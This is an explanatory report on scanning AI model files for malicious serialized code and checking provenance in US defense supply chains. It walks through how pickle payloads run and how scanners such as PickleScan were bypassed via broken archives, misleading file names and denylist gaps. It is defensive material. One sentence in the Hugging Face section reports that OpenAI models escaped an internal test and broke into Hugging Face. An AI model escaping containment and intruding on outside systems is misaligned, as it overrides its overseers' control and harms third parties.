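# Scanning model files for malicious code and provenance in defense AI supply chains

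## Model files, loading, and where a scan takes place

Model scanning is the inspection of AI model files for malicious code before anyone uses them. It is part of software supply-chain security, which aims to keep tampered components out of products built partly from other people's work. AI models pass between organizations as files, and some common file formats let whoever prepared the file run code of their choosing on the machine that opens it. Related measures deal with provenance, the record of who made a model, from what, and what was done to it afterwards. Scanning and provenance matter to armed forces because much of their AI now comes from commercial vendors and publicly downloadable models. In the United States the buyer is the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War.

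### What a model file holds

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. The weights are useless without the architecture, which specifies the model's layers, their sizes and their order. Most files also contain metadata, such as a version number or the names of the categories the model can recognize. A file saved partway through training may also hold the optimizer state, which the training program needs to resume where it stopped. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) counts this state among the normal contents of a saved model. The file often comes in a folder with other files, including Python scripts that prepare the input or define unusual layers. "Model file" can mean the single file or the whole set.

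Turning the model in a computer's memory into a file is serialization. Loading the file, or deserialization, is the reverse.

Model file formats differ because their users have different needs. A researcher halfway through training wants to save everything, including custom parts, and reopen it later. An engineer putting a finished model on a drone wants a file that loads fast and doesn't depend on the researcher's software. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on safer loading, describes the choice of format as a trade-off between security, flexibility and performance.

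*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) divides model file formats into data-based ones, which describe a model, and code-based ones, which store the model's code objects directly. Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, is code-based. Python programmers can define any kind of object, so a general-purpose format can't list them all in advance. Pickle instead stores the steps for rebuilding each object, such as fetching a function, calling it with given values and attaching the result. Loading the file carries out these steps. The function usually does something routine, like building an array of numbers, but it can also be one that runs an operating system command, and that command runs before the model is used. Malicious code placed in a model file to run this way is called a serialization attack. The official Python documentation,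 quoted in Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021), warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

The formats that matter most for the rest of the subject are these:

- PyTorch files come from the most popular framework for neural networks and traditionally contain a pickle. Current versions of PyTorch load only the weights unless the user asks for more, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.
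- Keras, a programming interface closely tied to Google's TensorFlow framework, saves a ZIP archive built around a text description of the layers. One kind of layer can carry Python code, and Keras has a "safe mode" setting that tries to block it.
- ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) reduces a model to a graph of predefined mathematical operations, so that a model from one framework can run in another. Researchers disagree somewhat about its safety: *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) puts ONNX on a list of methods open to injected code, while Digregorio and colleagues think arbitrary code execution unlikely.
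- GGUF, which dates from August 2023, serves mainly to load large language models quickly. It is a data format, but the files often include a text template, and Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* warns that a malicious template can run code if the loading program does not isolate it.
- Safetensors, which the company Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores the weights and a short header and has no means of calling code. Many leading models now come in this format by default, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025).

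Pickle is still in use. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories that appeared on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026, and found that 9.3% still contained pickle-based models, with a total of 9,544 files. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. File names are also a poor guide to whether a file needs pickle. Of 1,266 suspect files that had no valid scan result, 580 did not need it.

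Moving to a weights-only format is also only a partial fix. If the file holds only numbers, the code that defines the architecture has to come from somewhere else, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that code from an unverified source brings back the same risk. In the vehicle-detection example below, a scanner that read the weights but skipped the scripts beside them would have missed the more dangerous files.

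### Three questions about one file

People who ask whether a model is "safe" may mean any of three things.

Does the file run hostile code? A scanner can help here, because the evidence, if there is any, lies in the file.

To determine whether a model file is the one its maker issued, someone has to compare it with what the maker published, using a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) or a cryptographic signature. Reading the file alone cannot establish this.

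Checking whether a model behaves as it should requires testing, but testing can miss a behavioral backdoor, where the model behaves normally except in response to a secret trigger.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A safetensors file could be byte-for-byte identical to the one its maker released and still contain weights that make the model fail to detect any truck with a certain pattern on the roof. It would pass both a code scan and a signature check. If an intruder got into the maker's computers and planted a serialization attack before the release, the signature would be genuine but the file would be malicious. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance of March 2026 that the US National Security Agency co-signed, states that hashes and signatures verify a file against its source but do not cover changes made before publication.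 Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* likewise cautions that signed uploads guarantee where a file came from, not that it is harmless.

Hidden payloads fit the scheme badly. A hidden payload is malware stored inside the weights or metadata, and it does nothing until some other code extracts it. Loading the file may run nothing hostile, and the model may perform well. The joint guidance treats hidden payloads as a separate risk from serialization attacks and poisoned models.

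Confusing the questions has practical effects. Hugging Face marks a file "Safe" when its scans find no problem, which means only that those particular scanners detected nothing wrong in the code. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that this sort of security wording strongly shaped how secure the practitioners felt.

### From a model hub to a closed network

A hypothetical contractor is building software for an Army unit to find vehicles in drone video. Training a detector from scratch is expensive, so the contractor starts with open weights for a model from YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. Someone has posted the weights as a PyTorch pickle file on Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a public site for downloading models).

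Scan point 1 is the hub, at upload. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program over every file, lists the functions each pickle refers to, and uses two outside scanning services, Protect AI and JFrog. Digregorio and colleagues examined five hubs and found documented scanning of this kind only at Hugging Face. Even so, 685 of the pickle-based files that Qin and colleagues counted had no valid scan result, and Hugging Face writes that its scan is not foolproof and that users are still responsible for checking files. Hubs can also be attacked. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. An intruder on a hub could in principle replace a file after its maker had uploaded it.

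Scan point 2 is the contractor's network, after download and before anyone loads the file. This scan probably matters most for hostile code, because a serialization attack runs on the first machine that loads the file, which belongs to one of the contractor's engineers. The engineer could instead rely on a restricted loader, which refuses any function outside an approved list, but that may not work for this model. According to Qin and colleagues, the *PickleBall* restricted loader refused 36 of 51 harmless YOLO models when its developers tested it, because those models use unusual functions to rebuild some of their parts. An engineer with a deadline will be tempted to turn the restriction off.

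The contractor then trains the model further on military footage, saves the result, and converts it to ONNX for the small computer aboard the drone. Scan point 3 comes after this training. *ModelScan* (McRee, 2025) relays advice from Protect AI, the scanner's maker, to scan a model before loading it, after training it, and before deploying it. The new file needs its own scan because the hub's scan result and hash are for a different file. But the contractor has to load a pickle to convert it, and a clean scan of the ONNX file doesn't show whether the original pickle ran code on the contractor's network when it was loaded.

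Scan point 4 is the government's intake, when the Army program office receives the delivery. The delivery may well be a finished application with the model inside it, so the scanner has to find the model file before it can inspect it. This is also a good time to request documentation such as an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, data and software that went into the product. Without one, the program office may not learn that the detector was built from a model uploaded by someone it doesn't know.

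If the file passes, it goes into a model registry, the organization's own store of approved versions. Both the joint guidance and the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) recommend something similar. The registry is scan point 5. Staff can scan each file on entry and rescan the whole registry whenever a scanner is updated to detect a new kind of attack. Rescanning takes little effort and catches files admitted under older rules.

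The unit's operational network is closed, with no connection to the public internet, so someone has to carry the file across a controlled boundary, which is scan point 6. The Department's guide calls for controls on movement between environments, with manual and automated code reviews. The receiving team can scan the file again and compare its hash with the one in the registry to check whether it changed in transit.

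The last step is authorization, the Department's formal decision that a system may operate on its networks. Under the guide, authorization covers the system that hosts a model, not the model itself. The model's evidence goes into that system's package: where the model came from, how it was trained, the scan results, and the results of security tests. Adding a model to an already authorized system typically does not require a new decision, although the authorizing official can demand one. The guide still calls for a scan whenever a new model is added to a system (scan point 7).

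That request refers to "vulnerability and secure code scans", but a vulnerability scan ordinarily searches for known flaws in software, not for code planted in a model file. A program might arguably comply without opening the model. Elsewhere in the guide, the Department of Defense directs teams to AI-specific scanning tools in its own catalog. But it also concedes that there is no single answer to what evidence is sufficient, and nothing requires a program to use all seven points.

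### What is different about defense

Much of this path would be the same at a bank, but the adversary would be different. The Department's guide calls for products free of adversary influence, to a degree that fits the importance of the mission, and lists foreign intelligence collection and supply-chain exploitation among the risks. A criminal who uploads a malicious model typically wants passwords or cloud credentials from whoever downloads it. A state intelligence service can tailor a file to one contractor and test it against the openly available scanners first. It may also care less about running code than about making a detection model fail at a chosen time, so the model's behavior matters more in a military setting than in most others.

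Closed networks also change slowly. *Outpaced*, a study by Carroll (2026) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 projects in which authorization took up to 36 months. Carroll warns that no consistent government-wide figures exist, so the survey gives an indication rather than an average. Approvals are commonly valid for one to three years. In Carroll's hypothetical example, the program manager for a commercial drone swarm has software fixes ready and must either push them out and ask for forgiveness or wait months for a review. Reviewers are often unfamiliar with AI systems. The delay matters for scanning because the result in the package covers only the file as it was on the day of the scan, checked against the rules the scanner had then. A scanner on a closed network presumably goes out of date too, since its updates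 have to cross the same boundary.

A January 2026 Pentagon strategy memo directs that vendors be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It also treats slow authorizations as "blockers" to eliminate. Thirty days is ample time for an automated scan, which takes minutes, but not much time to find out how a model behaves.

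Military equipment also stays in service for a long time. The 2025 guide does not apply to systems already in operation, although the Department wants programs to adopt it at upgrades and annual reviews. A detector that entered service in 2023 may therefore never have had its model scanned.

The model is often several companies down the supply chain. If the contractor in the example sells its detector to a drone manufacturer, which sells the drone to the Army, the Army receives an aircraft and never handles a model file. Scan points 4 and 5 are then skipped unless someone insists on them. The guide covers weapons, edge devices (computers in the field, away from any data center) and systems that contractors run for the Department, and under the joint guidance, buyers should identify subcontractors as well as suppliers. But a buyer can enforce only what the contract contains. Carroll cites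 a 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, in which three of five weapon programs had no cybersecurity process requirements in their contracts at award, only vague phrases about being "cyber resilient" or complying with the Department's risk framework.

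## How scanners read a PyTorch pickle file

At scan point 2 the contractor's engineer has a PyTorch file on disk that nobody on the network has loaded yet. Scanners and safe loaders treat such a file quite differently, and the easiest way to see how is to give them all the same harmless file.

### A pickle that prints one line

A PyTorch file is a ZIP archive. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* lists its contents: a folder named `data` that holds the weights as blocks of raw numbers, small files for the version and byte order, and `data.pkl`, the pickle. The pickle contains the instructions for rebuilding the model using those blocks.

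The 45-byte pickle below contains no weights and prints "hello" when loaded. The listing follows the format of Python's built-in disassembler but leaves out six bookkeeping instructions. Python's *pickletools* documentation describes the disassembler as the safer way to inspect an untrusted pickle, because it doesn't execute anything.

```
 0: \x80 PROTO            4
 2: \x95 FRAME            34
11: \x8c SHORT_BINUNICODE 'builtins'
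22: \x8c SHORT_BINUNICODE 'print'
30: \x93 STACK_GLOBAL
32: \x8c SHORT_BINUNICODE 'hello'
40: \x85 TUPLE1
42: R    REDUCE
44: .    STOP
```

The numbers on the left are positions in the file. PROTO and FRAME give the version of the format and the length of what follows. The real work happens on a stack, a pile of values where each instruction adds to the top or takes from it:

1. Two instructions put the words `builtins` and `print` on the stack.
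2. STACK_GLOBAL takes both words off, imports the function `print` from the module `builtins` (Python's standard functions), and puts the function on the stack.
3. The next instruction adds the word `hello`, and TUPLE1 wraps it up as a list of arguments with one entry.
4. REDUCE takes the function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function. This is when "hello" appears on the screen.
5. STOP ends the program and hands over whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded object. Here that is an empty value, because `print` returns nothing.

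A comment in Python's source code describes the "pickle machine" that executes the instructions in a pickle file. The machine has no loops or conditions, and it executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches STOP. This makes a pickle much easier to analyze than an ordinary program, since a scanner never has to work out which branch will run. The functions that the pickle imports are harder to analyze, because their code is outside the file and can do anything that Python can do. Importing a module can itself cause harm because it runs the module's code, as Trail of Bits pointed out in 2021.

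A real model's pickle uses the same instructions. It imports a PyTorch function that rebuilds an array of numbers and calls it once for each array. A scanner therefore has to check which functions the file imports, because importing and calling functions aren't in themselves signs of an attack. A call to `print` could appear anywhere among the legitimate calls and would still run before the loading function returns.

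Hugging Face demonstrates the problem with a pickle that also prints one line, but does so by importing `exec`, a function that runs any text it receives as Python code, and giving it the text of a print command. A pickle cannot define a new function and can only refer to functions that already exist on the computer that loads it. `exec` is popular with attackers because it gets around this limit.

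These two files, the "print file" and the "exec file", are harmless and have the same visible effect. Five tools should treat them as follows, based on the tools' published rules.

| Tool | Print file | Exec file |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan (denylist scanner) | "Suspicious", not "dangerous" | "Dangerous" |
| ModelScan (denylist scanner) | No issues found | Flagged |
| Fickling (decompiler with stricter rules) | Flagged | Flagged |
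| ModelTracer (dynamic scanner) | Not flagged | Flagged for human review |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Refused | Refused |

### Looking up names: PickleScan and ModelScan

PickleScan is an open-source static scanner that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files. It goes through the instructions in order and collects the name of every function that the pickle imports. In the print file, the name comes in two pieces, so the scanner has to keep track of the stack to know what STACK_GLOBAL will fetch. It then checks each name against a denylist and a list of known harmless functions. The denylist contains `exec`, `eval`, and functions that pass commands to the operating system. A name on neither list gets the middle rating, "suspicious".

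`print` belongs in this middle group, but so does any dangerous function that the maintainers haven't thought of. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 1790*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one such function, which can start new programs. PickleScan rated it as merely suspicious, so files that used it got through. The suggested fix adds one line to the denylist.

Protect AI's ModelScan covers more formats, including those of Keras and TensorFlow. According to its page on PyPI, Python's public package index, it reads the file's bytes as if they were text and looks for signatures of unsafe code, without loading the model. It rates only known unsafe functions, so it should report nothing for the print file.

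Denylist scanning usually takes seconds. It runs nothing from the file and doesn't need the model's own software, so a scanner on a Linux machine can recognize a command meant for Windows. It also works well against unsophisticated attackers. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) found 14 malicious files among 12,973 models from Hugging Face. Nine of them contained the same code, which gave a remote attacker a command line on the victim's computer. When Casey et al. looked up one of the nine on the site, Hugging Face had already flagged its use of `exec`.

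A denylist misses any harmful function that isn't on it. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) argues that a complete denylist would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. To demonstrate this, the company uploaded a test file to Hugging Face with an import that would let an attacker swap in a different model from the internet, and no scanner there flagged it. Scanners can also fail because of a flaw in the program rather than its list, when they cannot parse a file that PyTorch loads without trouble.

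Denylists also produce false alarms because they match functions by name and ignore the arguments, which can determine whether a call is harmful. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. PickleScan and ModelScan both list it because an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function indirectly. But ordinary models often use `getattr` too, and *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) found that both scanners flagged harmless models because of it.

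### Reconstructing the program: Fickling

Fickling, which Trail of Bits introduced in 2021, is a decompiler: it turns the pickle's instructions back into readable Python without running them. For the print file the result is about as short as a program gets:

```
_var0 = print('hello')
result0 = _var0
```

*Malicious Models*, a tutorial by the security company 8kSec, runs PickleScan and Fickling on the same rigged file. PickleScan reports that the file imports a function for running system commands, while Fickling prints the whole command. An analyst can often tell from the command whether a flagged file came from an attacker, a researcher or a careless programmer.

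Fickling also applies stricter rules. Its list of unsafe modules, which OSV's *PYSEC 2026 1370* quotes, includes `builtins` as a whole, so `print` triggers the same objection as `exec`. (The database has an entry because the check overlooked this module.)

In 2025 Trail of Bits added an allowlist for AI models. To qualify as safe, a function must not:

- run code or lead to code running, in any form;
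- read or change the attributes of objects;
- import other Python objects or get hold of ones already loaded;
- start another round of deserialization.

Trail of Bits built the list by examining the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face and keeping the harmless imports. This was feasible because most models use the same few imports. An engineer can turn on the protection with one line of code. Python then checks each import against the list while loading a pickle and stops with an error at the first import that isn't on the list. `print` might well meet all four conditions, but models have no reason to call it, so it is presumably not on the list and the print file would fail to load.

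If developers forget to put a dangerous function on a denylist, an attack may succeed, whereas a forgotten entry on an allowlist usually means that a harmless model doesn't load and somebody complains. An allowlist only helps if the check works, however, and according to OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2150*, the allowlist check in Fickling's separate safety analysis never took effect in versions up to 0.1.11.

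### Watching what happens: ModelTracer

A dynamic scanner loads the file and records what happens. Casey and colleagues built one for their study, which later papers call ModelTracer. It loads each model inside a Docker container, which is sealed off so that a hostile file does no damage outside. It starts tracing just before the load and stops just after.

ModelTracer records the Python functions that run. Many libraries do part of their work in compiled code that Python's tracing can't follow, so ModelTracer also uses a Linux tool called strace to record system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It then searches these records for actions that open a network connection, start another program or change a file's permissions, and for uses of `exec` and `eval`, and a person reviews any matches.

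Loading the print file makes a system call that writes five letters and a line break to the screen. Writing to the screen isn't on ModelTracer's list, so it doesn't trigger a review. The exec file does get a review because of `exec`, though the reviewer would presumably dismiss it within a minute.

ModelTracer still uses a denylist, but a list of actions is far easier to complete than a list of function names. Many Python functions can start a program, but on Linux nearly all of them do it through the same few system calls, so dynamic scanning can catch a function that no static scanner lists.

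Harmless models make some of the same system calls as malicious ones. ModelTracer flagged 86 files, and 72 were false alarms. Each of those 72 had opened a network socket to its own machine and immediately closed it, probably to test the connection.

Newer designs look at more than single calls. Ali and Case's ModelShield looks for sequences, such as a model reading a private key, connecting to an outside address and then sending roughly the same number of bytes as it read. It also traces each system call back to the model operation that caused it, to separate the model's actions from the surrounding software's background activity. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an allowlist of what a model is expected to do to the computer while loading, making predictions or training, and treats everything else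 as suspect.

These tools can report only what happens during the test. ModelTracer stops monitoring once the model has loaded, so it misses code that runs at the first prediction. ModelShield also runs the model on made-up inputs, but a payload may run only on a specific input. Malicious code can also fail to run because the test machine lacks software it needs. In one test, ModelShield failed to flag 37 files labeled malicious. Five of them needed Python packages that the test machine lacked, and four called functions that exist only on Windows.

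This limitation matters most against a state intelligence service, which could write a payload that acts only on one contractor's network and does nothing in a scanner's container. The pickle machine has no conditional instructions, so any check for that network has to be in code that the pickle calls, and the call is visible in the file. A static scanner whose rules cover the called function will therefore flag the file wherever the scan takes place.

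Another 16 of the 37 files ModelShield missed only printed text. It is debatable whether these count as misses, because Ali and Case designed the tool to report only observable harm, and by that standard printing text is harmless. But a model doesn't need to print anything while loading, so these files show that someone put code into a model to see whether it would run. A defense buyer would probably want to know that before accepting anything else from the same source.

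### Refusing unknown functions: PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's own defense is a restricted loader, not a scanner. In "weights-only" mode, PyTorch replaces the ordinary pickle machine with one that accepts only the functions needed to rebuild plain weights and some simple types of data. The main ones listed in the loader's source code, which Debian publishes as *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, are PyTorch's functions for rebuilding arrays, its class for trainable parameters, and two of Python's standard containers. This mode became the default with PyTorch 2.6 in January 2025.

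The loader stops at the import of `print` and reports that the function "was not an allowed global by default", so "hello" is never printed. The exec file fails at the same point. The loader rejects any function that isn't on its allowed list without assessing whether it is dangerous, so it also blocks functions that nobody has ever used in an attack.

Many legitimate files fail too. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch's announcement of the new default, mikaylagawarecki explains that a plain dictionary of weights should load as before, but a file in which the developer saved the whole model as a Python object will fail. *PickleBall* reports that, of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15.4%) held at least one model that the loader would refuse. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

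The error message gives the user two options: add the function to the allowlist, if they trust it, or turn the restriction off. According to PyTorch, loading the file with the restriction off "will likely succeed" but may let the file run arbitrary code. Adding the function is much safer, but the user has to find out what it does. Sometimes a library makes the choice for the user. The developers of flair, a library for analyzing text, turned the restriction off in their loading code because their models need functions that aren't on the allowlist. Anyone who loads a flair model in the usual way therefore loses the protection, perhaps without noticing.

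Even with the restriction on, the loader does not protect against files designed to exhaust the computer's resources, and PyTorch cautions that memory corruption may still be possible. An allowlist also approves code by its name. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) showed that an attacker can bypass this check if they can replace the code behind an approved name.

For the contractor in the drone example, the loader protects the computer that uses it at the moment of loading, provided nobody has turned it off. It leaves no report for an authorization package and doesn't protect the next organization that receives the file. A scan produces a record but doesn't stop anyone from loading the file.

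### Severity levels and clean results

ModelScan rates each finding as critical, high, medium or low based on the function that the file calls. These ratings are easy to misread because in ordinary software security, a critical finding usually means a known flaw that an attacker could exploit to serious effect. According to the documentation for DefectDojo, a system for collecting results from security tools, ModelScan reports an unsafe operator rather than a known vulnerability, so its findings have no number from the public catalogs of flaws.

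McRee scanned a model that classifies the sentiment of text, and ModelScan found no issues. He then inserted a command that displayed his own Google Cloud credentials. The altered model ran the command and then made its normal prediction, so a user who judged it by its output would have noticed nothing wrong. ModelScan rated the altered file critical because the file called the function `system`, so the rating should have been the same if the command had only displayed the date.

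A critical rating therefore means that someone should inspect the file before anyone loads it, but a low rating or no rating doesn't mean that the file is harmless. PickleScan's documentation page on PyPI, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, defines three codes that the tool can return to other software. Code 0 means only that the "scan did not find malware", code 1 means that it did, and code 2 means that the scan failed. An automated pipeline that rejects only code 1 would therefore accept every file whose scan failed.

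A clean result from a static scanner means that the tool found no function in that exact file that counts as dangerous under its current list. A clean result from a dynamic scanner means that the file did nothing on the tool's list of harmful actions during one test on one machine. 8kSec warns that if a team scans one version of a model and then downloads the latest version from the hub, the result no longer applies, because the file may have changed.

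A scanner can also flag a harmless file. One of flair's models, which finds names of people and places in English text, has been downloaded more than a million times, and Hugging Face's scanner marks some of its imports as suspicious. *PickleBall* reports that the model is harmless, based on a manual analysis of the file's operations and a check of flair's source code to confirm that the library needs them. The functions looked suspicious because they belong to flair and few other models use them. A military program that trains specialized models with its own code should expect many similar false alarms.

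### Why Hugging Face labels files

Hugging Face runs its scans on every file in a repository, and runs them again each time someone commits a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. It combines tools that look for different things:

- ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, recognizes many kinds of dangerous file, but Hugging Face says it doesn't cover attacks through pickle.
- VirusTotal, which Hugging Face added in October 2025, checks a file with dozens of antivirus engines.
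- The pickle import scan lists the functions that a file imports and highlights the suspicious ones.
- Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, also covers Keras and other formats. The Protect AI page in Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* series says that it benefits from reports by people who hunt for flaws in return for bounties.
- JFrog's scanner takes any code it finds in a model and analyzes whether the code does something malicious, in order to reduce false alarms.

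The combination is useful because general antivirus software is poor at detecting malicious model files. Pradhan and colleagues list the results for a well-known test file that hides one pickle behind another. PickleScan flagged the file, but ClamAV did not, and only one of VirusTotal's 77 engines did. Using several scanners doesn't help much, though, if they all rely on similar lists of names.

When a scanner finds a file unsafe, Hugging Face shows a warning on the repository's page and advises the owner to remove the file. Its documentation describes no automatic block and doesn't explain why, but several reasons seem likely. Hugging Face notes on its JFrog page that code inside model weights "is not always malicious", and a rule that blocked every suspicious import would have taken down flair's popular model. The site also hosts files that researchers have rigged on purpose, and the documentation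 for both PickleScan and JFrog's scanner uses such files as demonstrations. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, so it would be hard to justify removing someone's work automatically because of a listing.

Labels only help if someone reads them. Casey and colleagues described a scheme that marked imports such as `exec` in red and less worrying ones in yellow, orange or grey. They objected that a color doesn't show what the code does. The file that opened a command line for a remote attacker got the same kind of flag as a file that used `exec` to print a greeting. A missing badge can mean that the scan is waiting to start, is still running, or ended in an error.

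More importantly for a defense contractor, the label is on the web page and not in the file. An engineer who downloads a model with a script, or takes it from a company's internal copy of the hub, may never see the warning. The contractor therefore has to scan the file again and decide which results should block it. Blocking only files rated "dangerous" lets in any function that the denylist lacks. Blocking everything outside an allowlist closes that gap, but then somebody has to read the library's source code for each unusual model, as *PickleBall* did for flair's.

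## The malicious models of 2025 and the flaws in PickleScan

Blocking files by their rating works only if the scanner produces a rating. In February 2025 the software security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but were not labeled "unsafe". PickleScan probably didn't get far enough into the files to rate them.

### Two broken pickles on Hugging Face

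Each model contained a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and gives the attacker a command line. The code sat at the start of the pickle, adapted to the victim's operating system, and connected to a fixed internet address.

The files were compressed as 7z instead of PyTorch's ZIP format, which ReversingLabs thinks is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. PyTorch's usual loading function can't open 7z archives, so a victim would have had to unpack the file first. The pickle inside was also broken shortly after the malicious code, so loading it would never have produced a working model.

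ReversingLabs tested whether the break alone was enough to defeat the scanner. It made a harmless pickle that writes a short text file to the disk, and a copy with one extra byte that made the end of the pickle invalid. PickleScan flagged the intact version, but for the damaged copy it reported an error and no dangerous functions. Python also gave an error on the damaged copy, but only after writing the text file.

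The pickle machine executes instructions in order, so damage at the end of a file doesn't stop earlier instructions from running. According to ReversingLabs, PickleScan first checked that the whole pickle was valid and looked for dangerous functions only if it was.

ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, 2025. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect dangerous functions in broken pickles. PickleScan added support for 7z in version 0.0.20, according to the change notes in Safety CLI's *Picklescan*. The release list in piwheels' *picklescan* dates that version to February 12, 23 days after the report.

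These two files were probably not meant for real victims. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs, who thought they looked more like a proof of concept. They did not imitate a popular model, and the 7z archive made them awkward to load. Somebody may have been testing what Hugging Face would let through. That isn't very reassuring for a defense buyer, because a competent attacker would run the same test before sending a file to a contractor.

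### JFrog's three flaws and the advisory of February 2026

On June 29, 2025, JFrog reported three more flaws to PickleScan's maintainers, who fixed them 65 days later, on September 2, in version 0.0.31. (piwheels dates the package to September 8.) The CVE catalog, a public list that numbers known software flaws, added the flaws on September 17. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), published on December 2, explains them in detail. The fix was three months old by then, though JFrog calls the flaws "zero-days", a term that usually means there is no fix yet. Because the article included working demonstrations, it was mainly a danger to people who hadn't updated.

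| Flaw | Class of weakness | Severity in the CVE entry | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-10155 | Scanner trusts the file's name over its contents | 9.3 | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10156 | Damaged archive stops the scan | 9.3 | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10157 | Denylist entry covers too little | 9.3 | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2026-53875 | Scanner and PyTorch identify an older file format differently | 7.1 | 1.0.3 |

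CVE-2025-10155 arose because PickleScan used a file's extension to determine how to read it, whereas PyTorch uses the contents. When the extension was misleading, PickleScan used the wrong method, hit an error and found nothing.

CVE-2025-10156 is a flaw in how PickleScan handled checksums, the numbers a ZIP archive stores so that software can detect accidental damage. A wrong checksum made PickleScan stop scanning the archive. PyTorch's developers turn that check off when they build the library, so PyTorch still loads the file.

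With CVE-2025-10157, the scan finished, but PickleScan compared module names exactly, so a denylist entry for a package did not cover its submodules. MITRE's *CVE-2025-10157* (2025) records that PickleScan labeled a file using one of these submodules "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

OSV's advisory *Picklescan (scan_pytorch) Bypass via dynamic eval MAGIC_NUMBER* (2026), published on February 18, covers the last flaw in the table. PyTorch's older file format, used before it adopted ZIP archives, begins with a fixed number that identifies the format. PickleScan and PyTorch obtained this number by different methods, so PyTorch could accept a file that made PickleScan stop with an error. Every PickleScan version before 1.0.3 had the flaw. piwheels dates the fixed version to February 16, two days before the advisory.

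The advisory gives no date for the original report, but it links to the same revision of PickleScan's code as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788*, which describes a flaw that version 0.0.27 fixed in August 2025. Either the flaw in the advisory went unfixed for about half a year after it was reported, or the person who found it was working from an old copy of the code.

The official entries match JFrog's account of the scores and versions, but they do not independently confirm how serious the flaws are. MITRE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) names JFrog as the organization that issued the entry, so the 9.3 is JFrog's own score. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10155* gives the same flaw 7.8, because GitLab assumes that the flaw can cause harm only after a user does something on their own machine, while JFrog assumes that no user action is necessary. GitLab's assumption seems closer to the truth, since a model file does nothing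 until someone loads it. For the checksum flaw, GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, lists a 9.8 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database beside JFrog's 9.3.

Some of the spread arises because several versions of the scoring system, CVSS, are in use. *CVE-2025-1945* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists an earlier PickleScan flaw as 5.3 (medium) under version 4.0 and 9.8 (critical) under version 3. A program office that rushes only "critical" updates might therefore install the fix at once or leave it for the next maintenance window, depending on which score it saw.

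### One file, two readers

JFrog traces the problem to PickleScan's assumption that it will interpret every file exactly as PyTorch would. Where the two differ, malicious code can go undetected. This explains the broken pickles, the misleading file names, the bad checksums and the flaw of February 2026. In all of these cases, PickleScan stopped processing a file but the loading software continued. The assumption does not really explain CVE-2025-10157, where PickleScan read the file correctly but then looked up the name incorrectly.

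Model loaders tolerate slightly damaged archives because users complain when a model won't open. PickleScan relied on Python's standard ZIP module, which is stricter. That strictness was less useful than it normally is in security software, because the people or programs using PickleScan were often lax about handling files it couldn't read.

Two earlier PickleScan flaws, found by Trevor Madge of the security company Sonatype in early 2025, also involved ZIP archives that crashed the scanner but loaded in PyTorch. Version 0.0.23 fixed both that March. Sonatype recommended a more tolerant ZIP reader that logs a warning and extracts whatever it can. Such a reader catches more, but it has to tolerate the same errors as PyTorch, even as PyTorch changes. The alternative is to reject malformed archives outright, which avoids having to predict how PyTorch will treat them.

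Running a second scanner adds less protection than one might expect because scanners can share flaws. According to OSV, the parsing error that PickleScan's maintainers fixed in version 0.0.27 also affected ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanners. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) treats such errors as a class of vulnerability and searches for them systematically in the scanners' code and the libraries they depend on. Qin and colleagues point to a related gap, in which a scanner never opens a packaged pickle that the framework would load.

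PyTorch's weights-only loader avoids the mismatch because the same code checks the file and loads it. It should have stopped at the malicious code in ReversingLabs' samples before reaching the broken part. A dynamic scanner also avoids most of the problem because it loads the file with the real framework, provided the user will have the same version.

### When a scan ends in an error

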